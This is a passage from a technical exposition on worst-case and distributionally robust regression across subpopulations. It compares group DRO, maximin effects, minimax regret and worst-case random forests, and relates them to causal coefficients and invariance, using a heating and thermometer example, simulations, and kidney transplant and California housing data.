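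The relative error is greater for regret. With a noise variance of 1 and a true regret of 0.05 in every subpopulation, the standard error is about 0.045, even if we know each subpopulation's best coefficients. The largest of 100 estimates averages about 0.16, roughly three times the true regret. Averaging the results over many repeated splits does not help, because the largest estimate is too high on average in every split.

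This bias also makes worst-case fits look worse relative to pooled least squares, because worst-case fits tend to equalise the losses of several subpopulations. In the running example, the group DRO predictor (1, 0.5) has a risk of 7.25 in both subpopulations. With 100 held-out observations from each, the larger of its two risk estimates averages about 7.8. The pooled predictor has risks of 2 and 14. These are so far apart that the larger estimate is almost always the one for subpopulation 2, and it averages 14. With many nearly tied subpopulations, the bias can hide an advantage of the worst-case fit.

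One remedy is to split the held-out data from each subpopulation in two, find the worst subpopulation on one half and measure its loss on the other. This estimate is no longer too high on average, but it can be too low if the subpopulation chosen on the first half is not actually the worst. Another useful check is to shuffle the subpopulation labels of the held-out observations and compute the largest risk again. If the real labels do not give a clearly larger value than shuffled ones, the data provide little evidence that the predictor does worse in some subpopulations than in others.

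### Which subpopulations carry the weight?

The algorithm of Mo and colleagues returns the weight of each subpopulation in the worst-case mixture along with the coefficients. These weights show how much data the fit really depends on. If the subpopulations share a Gram matrix and the weights are fixed, sampling error adds about

$$p\sum_k\frac{w_k^2\sigma_k^2}{n_k}$$

to the expected squared prediction error. For 12 covariates and a noise variance of 1, this is 0.0004 for a pooled fit to 100 centres with 300 patients each. It is 0.055 for a worst-case fit that puts half its weight on each of two centres with 110 patients.

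An analyst should examine the subpopulations with large weights. They may be truly unusual, but they may also be small, noisy or badly recorded. Refitting without each one in turn shows how much the predictor depends on it, and refitting on resampled data shows whether the same subpopulations keep their weights.

### Simulations with known coefficients

Mo and colleagues compared pooled least squares with the three worst-case criteria on simulated data, using 100 training subpopulations of 1,000 observations each and 10,000 new test subpopulations. The five covariates were uncorrelated and had unit variance. About 80% of subpopulations had coefficients from a ball of radius 1 around (1, 3, 3, 3, 3), and the rest from a ball of radius 3 around (3, 3, 3, 3, 3). The noise variance was 5 plus half the squared length of the coefficient vector, so subpopulations with larger coefficients were noisier.

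The small ball lies inside the large one, which makes it possible to calculate what each method would give with unlimited data from every possible subpopulation:

| Predictor | Average risk | Largest risk | Smallest explained variance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 27.7 | 69.4 | 5.5 | 21.2 |
| Group DRO | 43.6 | 52.1 | −22.2 | 36 |
| Maximin effect | 35.0 | 88.1 | 13.8 | 36 |
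| Minimax regret | 30.3 | 61.1 | 4.8 | 9 |

A predictor that is best on one worst-case criterion can be worse than pooled least squares on another. Compared with the pooled fit, group DRO and the maximin effect have larger worst-case regret, and minimax regret has slightly lower worst-case explained variance. In the simulations too, each method was best or nearly best on the criterion it optimises.

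Mo and colleagues then varied three features of the data, and each affected a different method:

- **Shares of the subpopulations.** The pooled fit got much worse as fewer training subpopulations came from the large ball. By the same calculation as in the table, its largest regret is 9 if they all come from there and 21.2 if only 20% do.
- **Differences in noise.** As the noise came to depend more strongly on the coefficients, the largest regret of group DRO rose steeply, in the calculation from 9 to 36.
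- **A common effect.** When they added the same amount to every coefficient, the largest regret of the maximin effect was unstable, because the maximin effect is not regression equivariant. Subtracting 2 from every coefficient, for example, makes it exactly zero.

Minimax regret was stable throughout and had the lowest worst-case regret. Both results were expected, because the method minimises worst-case regret and theory already shows that none of the three changes affects it. The simulations confirm that the theory holds in samples of this size, but they do not show how often real data have these features.

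### Kidney transplants in 100 centres

The real-data application differs between versions of the paper. In the first version, from May 2024, Mo and colleagues predicted how long after a kidney transplant the organ failed or the patient died. They used 12 patient and donor characteristics, such as age, diabetes and how long the kidney was kept cold. The data covered 41,799 patients in the 100 US centres with the best records, each with 210 to 1,255 patients. All these patients had already died or lost the transplant, so the results apply to the timing of failure among such patients, not to a new patient's risk of failure.

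They held out 100 patients from each centre, fitted the four methods to the rest, and averaged the largest regret over 30 random splits. The four methods performed similarly, with pooled least squares slightly better. Separate regressions had shown that coefficients and noise differed somewhat between centres, but evidently not enough for worst-case fitting to improve on pooled least squares.

Sampling error probably contributed to this result. The smallest centre had only 110 patients left for training, and a worst-case fit can depend heavily on a few small centres. The largest of 100 regrets, each estimated from 100 patients, is also noisy, which can hide small differences between methods.

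Mo and colleagues then altered the data of the centre with the largest sum of residuals. They added noise with variance up to 1 to its responses, increased the effect of every covariate there by up to 0.4, or did both. The noise could represent poorer measurement, and the stronger effects could represent differences in care after the transplant. The regret of group DRO rose much faster with the noise than that of the other methods. The pooled fit and the maximin effect became considerably worse as the covariate effects grew. Minimax regret did at least as well as the other methods under all the alterations.

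This protection can increase regret in the other 99 centres, which the largest regret does not show. Suppose that all centres are the same size and initially have the same coefficients, and that the covariates are uncorrelated with unit variance. If 12 coefficients in one centre each increase by 0.4, the pooled fit has a regret of about 1.88 there and almost none elsewhere. The minimax-regret predictor's coefficients lie halfway between the original and altered ones, giving a regret of 0.48 in every centre. Its largest regret is about a quarter of the pooled fit's, but its average regret is about 25 times as high. Which predictor is better depends on how much the one centre matters.

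The study also did not test the predictors on new centres, because every centre contributed training data. The evidence that minimax regret generalises to unseen subpopulations comes from the simulations.

### Worst-case random forests

Freni and colleagues tested worst-case fitting with random forests, which average the predictions of many regression trees. Their main method grows the trees in the usual way and then changes the number predicted in each region to minimise the largest loss over subpopulations. The loss can be risk, negative explained variance or regret.

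The paper's illustrative simulation has three subpopulations that differ in both their regression functions and their covariate distributions. Each method's error is the integrated squared difference between its fitted function and the function that minimizes the largest risk across the subpopulations. Averaged over 100 runs, this error was 2.25 for the worst-case forest, 4.48 for magging, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for a neural network trained by group DRO.

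The neural network had the same objective as the worst-case forest, so the network's poor result is not evidence against group DRO as a criterion. The network's training method comes from *Distributionally robust neural networks*, which applied it to classifying text and images. Freni and colleagues note that such methods are sensitive to the network's design and settings.

A second simulation shows more directly that protecting against the worst case raises the average risk. It has three equally large subpopulations and a single covariate with the same distribution in each. The ordinary forest had an average risk of 12.8 and a largest risk of 24.9. The worst-case forest had a higher average risk, 13.7, but its largest risk was only 16.8, close to the theoretical optimum of 16.6. Using the worst-case criterion to grow the trees from the start gave almost the same accuracy but took nearly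 40 times as long.

When all the subpopulations were identical, the worst-case forest did about as well as the ordinary one. Magging did worse, because it trains each of its separate forests on only a fraction of the data. The worst-case forest's advantage also shrank when the regions were very small. If each region contains a single observation, the trees already fit the training data perfectly, so no adjustment can improve the worst case.

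### California house prices

For a test on real data, Freni and colleagues predicted median house values in the 1990 US census from six characteristics, such as household income and the age of the houses. They treated the 25 largest counties of California as subpopulations and divided them into five regional groups. For each group, they trained on the other 20 counties and recorded the largest risk among the five left out:

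| Counties left out | Pooled linear regression | Ordinary forest | Forest minimising largest risk | Forest maximising smallest explained variance | Forest minimising largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 11.98 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 2.30 | 1.45 |
| Group II | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Group III | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| Group IV | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
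| Group V | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.06 | 0.55 |

The forest that minimised the largest risk beat the ordinary forest in four of the five groups, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them. It improved on the ordinary forest by 23% in group III but by only 3% to 7% in the other three. In group II, its largest risk was 24% higher than the ordinary forest's. Magging beat the ordinary forest only in group III, by about 1%, and the neural network did not beat it in any group.

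The other two criteria did worse than the ordinary forest in every group except group II. Maximising the smallest explained variance shrank the predictions towards zero, as it does in linear models. The table reports only risk, so it does not show whether these forests succeeded on the criteria they were fitted to optimise. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of criterion. Replacing the pooled linear regression with an ordinary forest reduced the largest risk in every group, and by about 90% in group I, where the linear predictions failed badly in at least one county.

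Freni and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of five counties to leave out. The forest that minimised the largest risk beat the ordinary one in 126 of them, with a p-value of 0.0001. That p-value overstates the evidence, because the test treats the 200 results as independent although they all come from the same 25 counties. Marin, San Francisco and San Mateo were hard to predict from almost anywhere else, and half of all sets of five include at least one of them, so a few counties probably decided many of the comparisons.

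"Maximin Effects, Minimax Regret and Causal Interventions in Linear Models for Heterogeneous Data" identifies three hard-to-predict counties by training a forest on each county and testing it on every other one. Errors within counties were fairly small and similar, so these three were hard to predict because they differed from the others, not because their prices were unusually noisy. An analyst can run this check before choosing a criterion. If predictors trained on other counties do about as well as a county's own, worst-case fitting offers little benefit.

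### When does worst-case fitting pay?

Worst-case fitting helped most in the simulations with large differences between subpopulations and plenty of data from each. It did not help in the unaltered kidney data, where the differences were modest and some centres were small. Even when differences are large, worst-case fitting does not help if the new subpopulations do not resemble the difficult ones in the training data. Freni and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the result in group II, whose counties were relatively easy to predict.

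The future mix of subpopulations also matters. In the second forest simulation, the ordinary forest has lower average risk when each subpopulation supplies a third of future cases. If the share of the ordinary forest's worst subpopulation rises to about 40% and the other two split the rest equally, the worst-case forest has lower average risk too. An analyst who expects a shift of that size has reason to prefer the worst-case forest even if they care only about average risk.

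## When the worst case over interventions gives the causal coefficients

When subpopulations differ because of interventions on the covariates, the predictor that minimizes the worst-case risk over all such interventions, however strong, has the causal coefficients.

### The worst case over all interventions

Bühlmann states this result for interventions that satisfy two conditions. They do not act directly on the response, and they do not change the equation that generates the response from its direct causes. They can change the covariates in any other way. Let $\gamma$ be the vector of causal coefficients. In every subpopulation the response is then

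$$Y=X^\top\gamma+\varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the direct causes and always has the same distribution, with variance $\sigma^2$. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of all interventions that satisfy the conditions, the result is

$$\arg\min_\beta\max_{e\in\mathcal F}E_e\big[(Y-X^\top\beta)^2\big]=\gamma.$$

To see why, first predict with $\gamma$. The prediction error is $\varepsilon$, so the risk is $\sigma^2$ in every subpopulation, whatever the intervention did to the covariates. Now take any other vector $\beta$, and imagine an experimenter who sets every covariate at random, independently of the other covariates and of $\varepsilon$, with variance $c$. This intervention satisfies both conditions, and the risk of $\beta$ under it is

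$$\sigma^2+c\,\|\gamma-\beta\|^2.$$

The experimenter can make $c$ as large as desired, so the worst-case risk of $\beta$ is infinite.

According to the course page *From causal inference to out-of-distribution generalization simulation* (2023), Meinshausen (2018) derived the same result in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View* for interventions that fix the covariates at chosen values. The worst-case loss is again the noise variance for the causal coefficients and infinite for all others.

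The three worst-case criteria differ in how strong the interventions must be. For risk, even a weak experiment is enough, because any positive $c$ gives every vector other than the causal coefficients a risk above $\sigma^2$. For regret, the interventions generally have to be unlimited, because the causal predictor has no regret in the experiment but can have a large regret in a subpopulation where a variable caused by the response predicts it very well.

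For explained variance, even unlimited interventions do not single out the causal coefficients. If an intervention holds every covariate at its mean, no predictor explains any variance, so the best possible worst case is zero. Every predictor $t\gamma$ with $t$ between 0 and 2 achieves this, including the causal predictor ($t = 1$) and always predicting zero ($t = 0$).

### Invariance since Haavelmo

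The argument depends on invariance, which here means that the distribution of the response given its direct causes is the same in every subpopulation. Other writers call this autonomy or modularity. Bühlmann traces the idea to Haavelmo's 1943 paper, which also distinguished prediction from intervention. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) describes the worst-case result as a direct implication of invariance.

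The course page illustrates invariance with altitude and temperature. Altitude affects temperature by a physical mechanism, which stays the same if we move the weather stations to higher ground. But the best guess of a station's altitude from its temperature can change, because it depends on where we put the stations.

Haavelmo observed that causal relationships imply invariance. Bühlmann notes that the reverse inference, from invariance to causes, received no attention until the recent work of Peters and colleagues. It is harder because a set of covariates can be invariant across the observed subpopulations without being the set of direct causes.

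*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of the worst-case result that assumes only invariance. Suppose the distribution of the response given a set $S$ of covariates is always the same, and the worst case ranges over all joint distributions that preserve it. Then no predictor has a smaller worst-case risk than the regression on $S$ alone.

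The proof takes any such distribution and builds a second one in which the covariates outside $S$ keep their own distribution but are independent of everything else. These covariates don't help predict the response in the second distribution, so a predictor that uses them does no better there than the regression on $S$ does in the first. If the subpopulations come from interventions on variables other than the response, the direct causes form an invariant set, so the theorem applies to the causal predictor.

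They also looked for this pattern in yeast data from experiments that deleted one gene at a time. The task was to predict a target gene's activity from the activity of ten other genes, including the deleted one. Ordinary pooled regression still predicted well when the deleted gene was a cause of the target. When it wasn't, pooled regression did much worse, and predicting the target's average activity worked comparatively well. The contrast is stronger than it would be for typical genes, because the researchers chose non-causal cases in which the two genes were strongly correlated.

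### An example with a cause and an effect

A second running example has three variables. Let $Y$ be the temperature of a room, $X_1$ the output of its heating and $X_2$ the reading of a thermometer in the room, all centred. Suppose that $X_1$ has variance 1 and

$$Y=X_1+\varepsilon,\qquad X_2=Y+\eta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ has variance 1, $\eta$ has variance $v$, and $X_1$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent. The causal coefficients are (1, 0). An intervention replaces the thermometer with a more or less precise one, which changes $v$ and nothing else.

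The predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has the error $(1-a-b)X_1+(1-b)\varepsilon-b\eta$, so its risk is

$$(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2+b^2v.$$

Only the first term contains $a$, and it vanishes if $a=1-b$. This is the best choice of $a$ for every $v$, so we can restrict attention to coefficients $(1-b,b)$, whose risk is

$$R_v(b)=(1-b)^2+b^2v.$$

A larger $b$ removes more of the noise $\varepsilon$ from the prediction error but adds more of the thermometer's error. For a known $v$, the risk is smallest at $b=1/(1+v)$, where it equals $v/(1+v)$. The best coefficients are (0, 1) with a perfect thermometer ($v=0$) and (0.5, 0.5) with $v=1$.

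If $v$ has no upper limit, every non-zero $b$ has infinite worst-case risk, so the best predictor is the causal one, (1, 0), which ignores the thermometer and always has a risk of 1. Minimising the largest regret gives the same predictor, since the regret of (1, 0) never exceeds 1.

### Interventions of limited strength

Now suppose that $v$ can be anything from 0 to a known limit $V$. The risk rises with $v$, so the worst case is always $v=V$, and the minimax-risk solution is the least-squares solution for that case:

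$$b_{\text{risk}}=\frac{1}{1+V}.$$

The regret is the risk minus $v/(1+v)$, which simplifies to

$$(1+v)\Big(b-\frac1{1+v}\Big)^2.$$

For a fixed $b$ this is a convex function of $v$, so its largest value is at $v=0$ or $v=V$. At $v=0$ it equals $(1-b)^2$, which falls as $b$ rises to 1. At $v=V$ it rises with $b$ once $b$ exceeds $1/(1+V)$. The largest regret is smallest where the two are equal:

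$$1-b=\sqrt{1+V}\Big(b-\frac1{1+V}\Big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad b_{\text{regret}}=\frac1{\sqrt{1+V}}.$$

The maximin effect is the same as the minimax-risk solution here. Changing the thermometer does not change the room's temperature, so the response variance is always 2, and explained variance is 2 minus the risk. The two solutions are also the same whenever the interventions affect only variables that do not influence the response, directly or indirectly.

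For $V=3$, the minimax-risk and maximin solution has $b=0.25$, and the minimax-regret solution has $b=0.5$. The table gives their risks for thermometers within this limit and for one far outside it.

| Predictor | Coefficients | Risk at $v=0$ | $v=1$ | $v=3$ | $v=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimax risk, maximin effect | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
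| Minimax regret | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Best for each $v$ | | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

Minimax regret puts more weight on the thermometer because ignoring a precise one causes a large regret. As $V$ grows, both solutions approach the causal coefficients, but minimax regret does so much more slowly:

| Limit $V$ | $b$, minimax risk | Largest risk | $b$, minimax regret | Largest risk |
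|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

Coefficients close to the causal ones do not guarantee a worst-case risk close to that of the causal predictor. The worst-case risk of the minimax-regret predictor is $2-2/\sqrt{1+V}$, which approaches 2 as $V$ grows, twice the causal predictor's risk. The predictor's weight on the thermometer shrinks, but the thermometer's possible error grows just as fast. When $V$ is above 3, the causal predictor has the lower worst-case risk.

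The minimax-regret solution also changes if we know that no thermometer is perfect. If $v$ is at least $v_0$, the solution becomes $b=1/\sqrt{(1+v_0)(1+V)}$, the geometric mean of the best values of $b$ at $v=v_0$ and $v=V$. For $v$ between 1 and 3, this is about 0.35. The minimax-risk solution stays at 0.25 because it depends only on the upper limit $V$.

### Which parts of the system can change?

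Strong interventions lead to the causal coefficients only if they affect the right variables. Suppose the variance of the heating output $X_1$ can grow without limit, but $v$ still cannot exceed 3. The risk then contains $(1-a-b)^2$ multiplied by that variance, which forces $a+b=1$. This choice was already optimal, so the minimax-risk solution stays at (0.75, 0.25). A large change in the heating also changes the room's temperature and the reading, and the predictor remains accurate.

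If interventions act on the response instead, the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk can be the opposite of the causal one. Let the variance of $\varepsilon$ grow without limit, for example because people open windows, while $v$ stays below 3. The risk now contains $(1-b)^2$ times this variance, so the worst-case risk is finite only if $b=1$. The best predictor with $b=1$ is (0, 1), which relies entirely on the thermometer. This does not contradict Bühlmann's result, which assumes that no intervention acts directly on the response.

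Measurement error in a cause also violates the conditions. Suppose the heating output affects the temperature as before, but the recorded value of $X_1$ contains an error of variance up to $g$, and we have no thermometer. The risk of the coefficient $a$ is at most $(1-a)^2+1+a^2g$, and the minimax-risk solution is $a=1/(1+g)$. This is 0.5 for $g=1$ and approaches zero as $g$ grows, although the causal coefficient is 1. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues point out that ridge regression, which penalises large squared coefficients, is optimal for errors of this kind.

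Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' theorem can also produce non-causal coefficients. If the thermometer always has $v=1$, only the distribution of $X_1$ changes, and the noise is normal, then the distribution of $Y$ given both covariates is invariant. The theorem can then be applied to the set containing both covariates, and it gives the coefficients (0.5, 0.5). Its worst case does not include thermometers with a different $v$, so the predictor can still use the thermometer.

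### Hidden causes and nonlinear relationships

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out when the causal function is minimax optimal for risk. They allow nonlinear functions and hidden variables that influence both the covariates and the response. Let $f(X)$ be the causal function and $\xi$ the rest of the response, so that $Y=f(X)+\xi$. For any other function $g$, the risk under intervention $i$ is

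$$E_i\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]+E[\xi^2]+2E_i\big[\xi\,(f(X)-g(X))\big].$$

Because of the last term, $g$ can be better than $f$. If the covariates carry information about $\xi$, this term can be negative and larger in magnitude than the first. In the thermometer example, the three terms are $b^2(1+v)$, 1 and $-2b$. The reading carries information about $\varepsilon$, so a small positive $b$ reduces the risk.

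A thermometer reading is related to the response because it is an effect of the response, rather than because the two share a hidden cause, but Christiansen and colleagues show that their model also covers this case. They rewrite a chain from $X_1$ to $Y$ to $X_2$ as a model in which $\varepsilon$ is a hidden influence on both $Y$ and $X_2$. Both versions give the same data and the same results when an intervention shifts $X_2$. Shifting $X_2$ by a fixed amount $d$ adds $b^2d^2$ to the risk, just as increasing $v$ by $d^2$ would.

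An intervention is confounding-removing if it makes the covariates independent of the hidden variables. The last term of the risk is then zero, so every function has a risk of at least $E[\xi^2]$. The causal function has exactly this risk under every intervention. It is therefore a minimax-risk solution if the set contains even one confounding-removing intervention, even when all the interventions are weak.

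One example is a disconnected thermometer whose display shows random numbers with variance 2, the same variance as the readings of a perfect thermometer. The risk is then $(1-a)^2+1+2b^2$, which exceeds 1 for every predictor except (1, 0). Adding this single case to the thermometers with $v\le3$ moves the minimax-risk solution from (0.75, 0.25) to (1, 0).

Minimax regret moves the coefficients only part of the way to the causal ones. If the thermometer is either perfect or disconnected in this way, the minimax-regret predictor is about (0.75, 0.40), with a regret of 0.38 in both cases. The causal predictor has no regret with the disconnected thermometer but a regret of 1 with the perfect one. An analyst who wants the causal coefficients from a limited set of interventions therefore has to minimise risk instead of regret.

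The causal function may be only one of several minimax-risk solutions. If the disconnected display always shows the average reading, which is zero after centring, the coefficient on the reading has no effect there. The predictor (1, 0.2) then ties with (1, 0) for the smallest worst-case risk over this display and all thermometers with $v\le3$. It also has a lower risk than (1, 0) with every working thermometer, for example 0.8 against 1 at $v=3$.

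Even if no intervention removes the confounding, the worst case can still give the causal coefficients when the interventions are arbitrarily strong. For linear functions, Christiansen and colleagues prove that the causal function is the unique minimax-risk solution if the interventions make the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix arbitrarily large, meaning the covariates can vary without limit in every direction at once. Unlimited shifts of all covariates meet this condition.

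Changing only $v$ does not meet this condition, since the variance of $X_1$ stays at 1. The thermometer example still leads to the causal coefficients because $X_1$ is independent of $\varepsilon$. Suppose a hidden variable gave $X_1$ and $\varepsilon$ a covariance of 0.5, perhaps because people turn the heating up when sunshine is also warming the room. Letting $v$ grow without limit would still remove the thermometer from the predictor, but the best coefficient on $X_1$ would be 1.5, not the causal value 1. Only interventions on the heating itself would restore the causal value.

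When the causal function is not optimal, it cannot be arbitrarily far from the functions that beat it. If $g$ has a worst-case risk no larger than that of $f$, then under every intervention

$$E_i\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]\le4\operatorname{Var}(\xi).$$

The two predictions differ by the same amount as their errors. Each error has a root mean square of at most the standard deviation of $\xi$, so the root mean square of the difference is at most twice that standard deviation. For $V=3$ in the thermometer example, the mean squared difference between the causal and minimax-risk predictions is at most 0.25, far below the bound of 4. The bound applies only to the predictions, and the coefficients can differ much more if the covariates hardly vary in some direction.

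### Causal predictors under mild changes

Interventions are seldom arbitrarily strong in practice, so Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues consider exact invariance too conservative. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) agree in *Causality-oriented robustness*, and add that a causal predictor can be a poor choice for moderately changed data even when an analyst can identify the causal structure.

The thermometer example supports this objection. The causal predictor, which uses the heating alone, has twice the risk of least squares at $v=1$ and eleven times the risk at $v=0.1$. If the worst thermometer in use has $v=3$, the predictor (0.75, 0.25) has lower risk than the causal one for every thermometer in use.

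But a non-causal predictor's guarantee depends on the assumed limit on the interventions being right. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a minimax-risk solution for one set of interventions has a worst-case risk no larger than the causal function's over any subset of it. The causal function has the same risk under every intervention, so its worst-case risk does not fall when the set shrinks. Under interventions outside the assumed set, the minimax solution can do worse than the causal function.

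In the thermometer example, this leaves some margin for error. A predictor with coefficient $b$ beats the causal one as long as $v$ is below $2/b-1$. For the minimax-risk solution this threshold is $2V+1$, so a predictor designed for $V=3$ beats the causal one until $v$ reaches 7. For minimax regret the threshold is $2\sqrt{1+V}-1$. This equals $V$ at $V=3$, but at $V=8$ it is only 5, so the predictor can be worse than the causal one even when $v$ stays within the limit $V$.

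Sometimes the data cannot limit how large a covariate might become after an intervention. Christiansen and colleagues construct a model in which a hidden variable affects the covariate and the response, but the hidden variable's scale does not affect the observed data. An intervention then makes the covariate proportional to the hidden variable. The covariate's new size depends on the unknown scale, so any coefficient other than the causal one can perform arbitrarily badly. Caution is justified here because a moderate limit would be a guess.

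The causal predictor can also be better on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a setting where the response affects another variable, and this dependence varies at random between subpopulations. In the thermometer example, let $X_2=sY+\eta$, where $\eta$ has variance 1 and the slope $s$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Suppose there are two equally large training subpopulations, and both happen to have a slope of 1. The pooled fit is then (0.5, 0.5). In new subpopulations, its risk is 0.5 if the slope is 1 and 3.5 if it is −1, so its average risk is 2, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

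This advantage comes from having few training subpopulations. With many, positive and negative slopes would nearly cancel, and the pooled fit would approach (1, 0). If the slopes had a non-zero average, the pooled fit to many subpopulations would use $X_2$ and do better on average than the causal predictor. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also tried their method on data from schools, where it did no better or worse than pooling. They attributed this to small differences between the subpopulations.

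### Why a maximin effect need not be causal

In both worst cases, an adversary sees the predictor and then chooses the subpopulation where it performs worst. For a maximin effect with a common covariate distribution, the adversary chooses coefficients from the convex hull of the observed ones and must leave the covariate distribution fixed. In the causal result, the adversary instead changes the covariates, without limit, while the response keeps the same dependence on its causes.

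The two problems also assume different sources of variation. Meinshausen and Bühlmann let the coefficients differ between observations for any reason. In the first running example, with coefficients (1, 3) and (1, −1), the second covariate could be a cause whose effect is 3 in one subpopulation and −1 in the other. There would then be no single vector of causal coefficients. The maximin effect is (1, 0), so the second covariate would get a coefficient of zero even though it affects the response in both subpopulations.

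A non-zero maximin effect does not show causation either. Suppose an analyst observes two subpopulations in the thermometer example, with $v=0$ and $v=3$. Their coefficients are (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.25), and the maximin effect equals the second pair. It gives the thermometer a positive coefficient, although the thermometer's causal coefficient is zero.

Observing more thermometers would not make the maximin effect equal the causal vector (1, 0), which lies outside the hull of the observed coefficients. The maximin effect would still be the least-squares solution for the least precise thermometer observed, and that solution always has a positive coefficient on the reading. Only the other adversary, who can choose a thermometer worse than any in the data, forces the coefficient to zero.

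*Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) interprets a non-zero maximin effect as meaning that the covariate is worth including in a predictive model for the target population. This is correct here, since using the thermometer lowers the largest risk from 1 to 0.75. But unlike the causal coefficients, the maximin effect can change with the covariate distribution of the target population.

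The two adversaries can still lead to the same predictor. If the thermometer in one of the observed subpopulations is disconnected and shows random numbers, the least-squares coefficients in that subpopulation are (1, 0), and so is the maximin effect. But the maximin effect was also (1, 0) in the first running example, where the second covariate could be a cause with opposite effects in the two subpopulations. An analyst who knows only the maximin effect cannot tell these situations apart.

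## Moving from observed differences towards the causal coefficients

An adversary who can choose any thermometer forces the predictor to put no weight on the reading, but an analyst has data from only a few thermometers. Suppose there are two, with error variances $v=1$ and $v=3$. As before, a predictor with weight $1-b$ on the heating and $b$ on the reading has a risk of $(1-b)^2+b^2v$, and the causal coefficients are (1, 0).

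None of the criteria discussed so far gives $b=0$. Their values of $b$ range from 0.25 for group DRO and the maximin effect to 0.354 for minimax regret. Yet comparing the two subpopulations shows that the thermometer reading is not a cause. For any coefficients $(a,b)$, the risk is $2b^2$ higher with the less precise thermometer, so the two risks are equal only if $b=0$.

### Testing sets of covariates

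Peters and colleagues look for this kind of stability with hypothesis tests. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests for every set of covariates whether the distribution of the response given that set is the same in all observed subpopulations. It reports only the covariates that belong to every set that passes.

Bühlmann explains why this protects against false discoveries. If no intervention acts on the response and each test has a 5% error rate, the set of true causes passes its test at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, all the reported covariates are true causes, because the method reports only covariates that belong to every set that passes. This holds even if the subpopulations hardly differ, though the method then reports few covariates or none.

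In the thermometer example, the set containing only the heating passes, but so does the empty set, because changing the thermometer leaves the distribution of the temperature unchanged. The two sets have no covariate in common, so the method reports nothing. If the variance of the heating output also differed between the subpopulations, the empty set would fail, and the method would correctly report the heating.

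The number of sets is another problem, since 25 covariates give more than 33 million. Bühlmann notes that an algorithm can sometimes avoid testing them all, but not in the worst case. He suggests using ordinary regression to discard some covariates first.

### Extrapolating with a negative weight

Instead of testing sets, we can extrapolate from the observed risks. Give the risk at $v=3$ a weight of $1+g$ and the risk at $v=1$ a weight of $-g$. The weights sum to one, so the combination is

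$$(1+g)R_3(b)-gR_1(b)=(1-b)^2+b^2(3+2g).$$

This is exactly the risk for a thermometer with error variance $3+2g$, which nobody has observed. Its minimum is at

$$b=\frac1{4+2g},$$

which tends to zero as $g$ grows. A larger $g$ therefore protects against less precise thermometers, at the cost of a higher risk with the observed ones:

| Method | $b$ | Risk at $v=1$ | Risk at $v=3$ | Risk at $v=15$ |
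|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 0.354 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| Pooled, equal shares | 0.333 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 2.11 |
| Group DRO ($g=0$) | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Negative weight, $g=1$ | 0.167 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Negative weight, $g=5$ | 0.071 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Causal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, turn this idea into a general method, negative-weight distributionally robust optimisation (NegDRO). It minimises the largest weighted sum of the risks, where the weights sum to one and each can be as low as $-g$. The worst choice puts a weight of $-g$ on every subpopulation except the one with the largest risk. For $K$ subpopulations the problem is therefore

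$$\min_\beta\left\{\max_kR_k(\beta)+gK\Big[\max_kR_k(\beta)-\frac1K\sum_kR_k(\beta)\Big]\right\}.$$

With $g=0$ this is group DRO. As $g$ grows, the bracket forces the risks to become equal, and the first term selects the predictor with the smallest risk among those that equalize the risks.

### Which differences are enough?

Equal risks identify the causal coefficients only if the subpopulations differ in certain ways. Wang and colleagues assume additive interventions, which add random amounts to the covariates and are uncorrelated with the rest of the system. The equation for the response stays the same, but hidden variables may influence both the response and the covariates.

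Let $\gamma$ be the causal coefficients and $\xi$ the noise in the response, with variance $\sigma^2$. The covariances between the covariates and $\xi$ form a vector $c$, which is the same in every subpopulation because the interventions are uncorrelated with $\xi$. The risk of a predictor that differs from the causal one by $u$ is then

$$R_k(\gamma+u)=\sigma^2-2c^\top u+u^\top\Sigma_ku.$$

Only the last term depends on the subpopulation, so the causal predictor, with $u=0$, has the same risk in every subpopulation. It is the only predictor with this property if some mixture of subpopulations has a larger Gram matrix than a mixture of other subpopulations, meaning that $u^\top\Sigma u$ is larger for every non-zero $u$. Wang and colleagues state this condition in terms of the strength of the interventions, but in their model an analyst can check it from the covariates alone.

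Two subpopulations can be enough, however many covariates there are, if the interventions in one are stronger in every direction. Three are not enough if there are three covariates and each subpopulation has an intervention of the same strength on a different one. No mixture of the subpopulations then has stronger interventions than another in every direction, and several predictors have equal risks. Adding a fourth subpopulation without interventions is enough, because an equal mixture of the first three has stronger interventions than the fourth in every direction. Wang and colleagues prove that having one mixture with stronger interventions than another in every direction is also necessary when each subpopulation has an intervention on at most one covariate.

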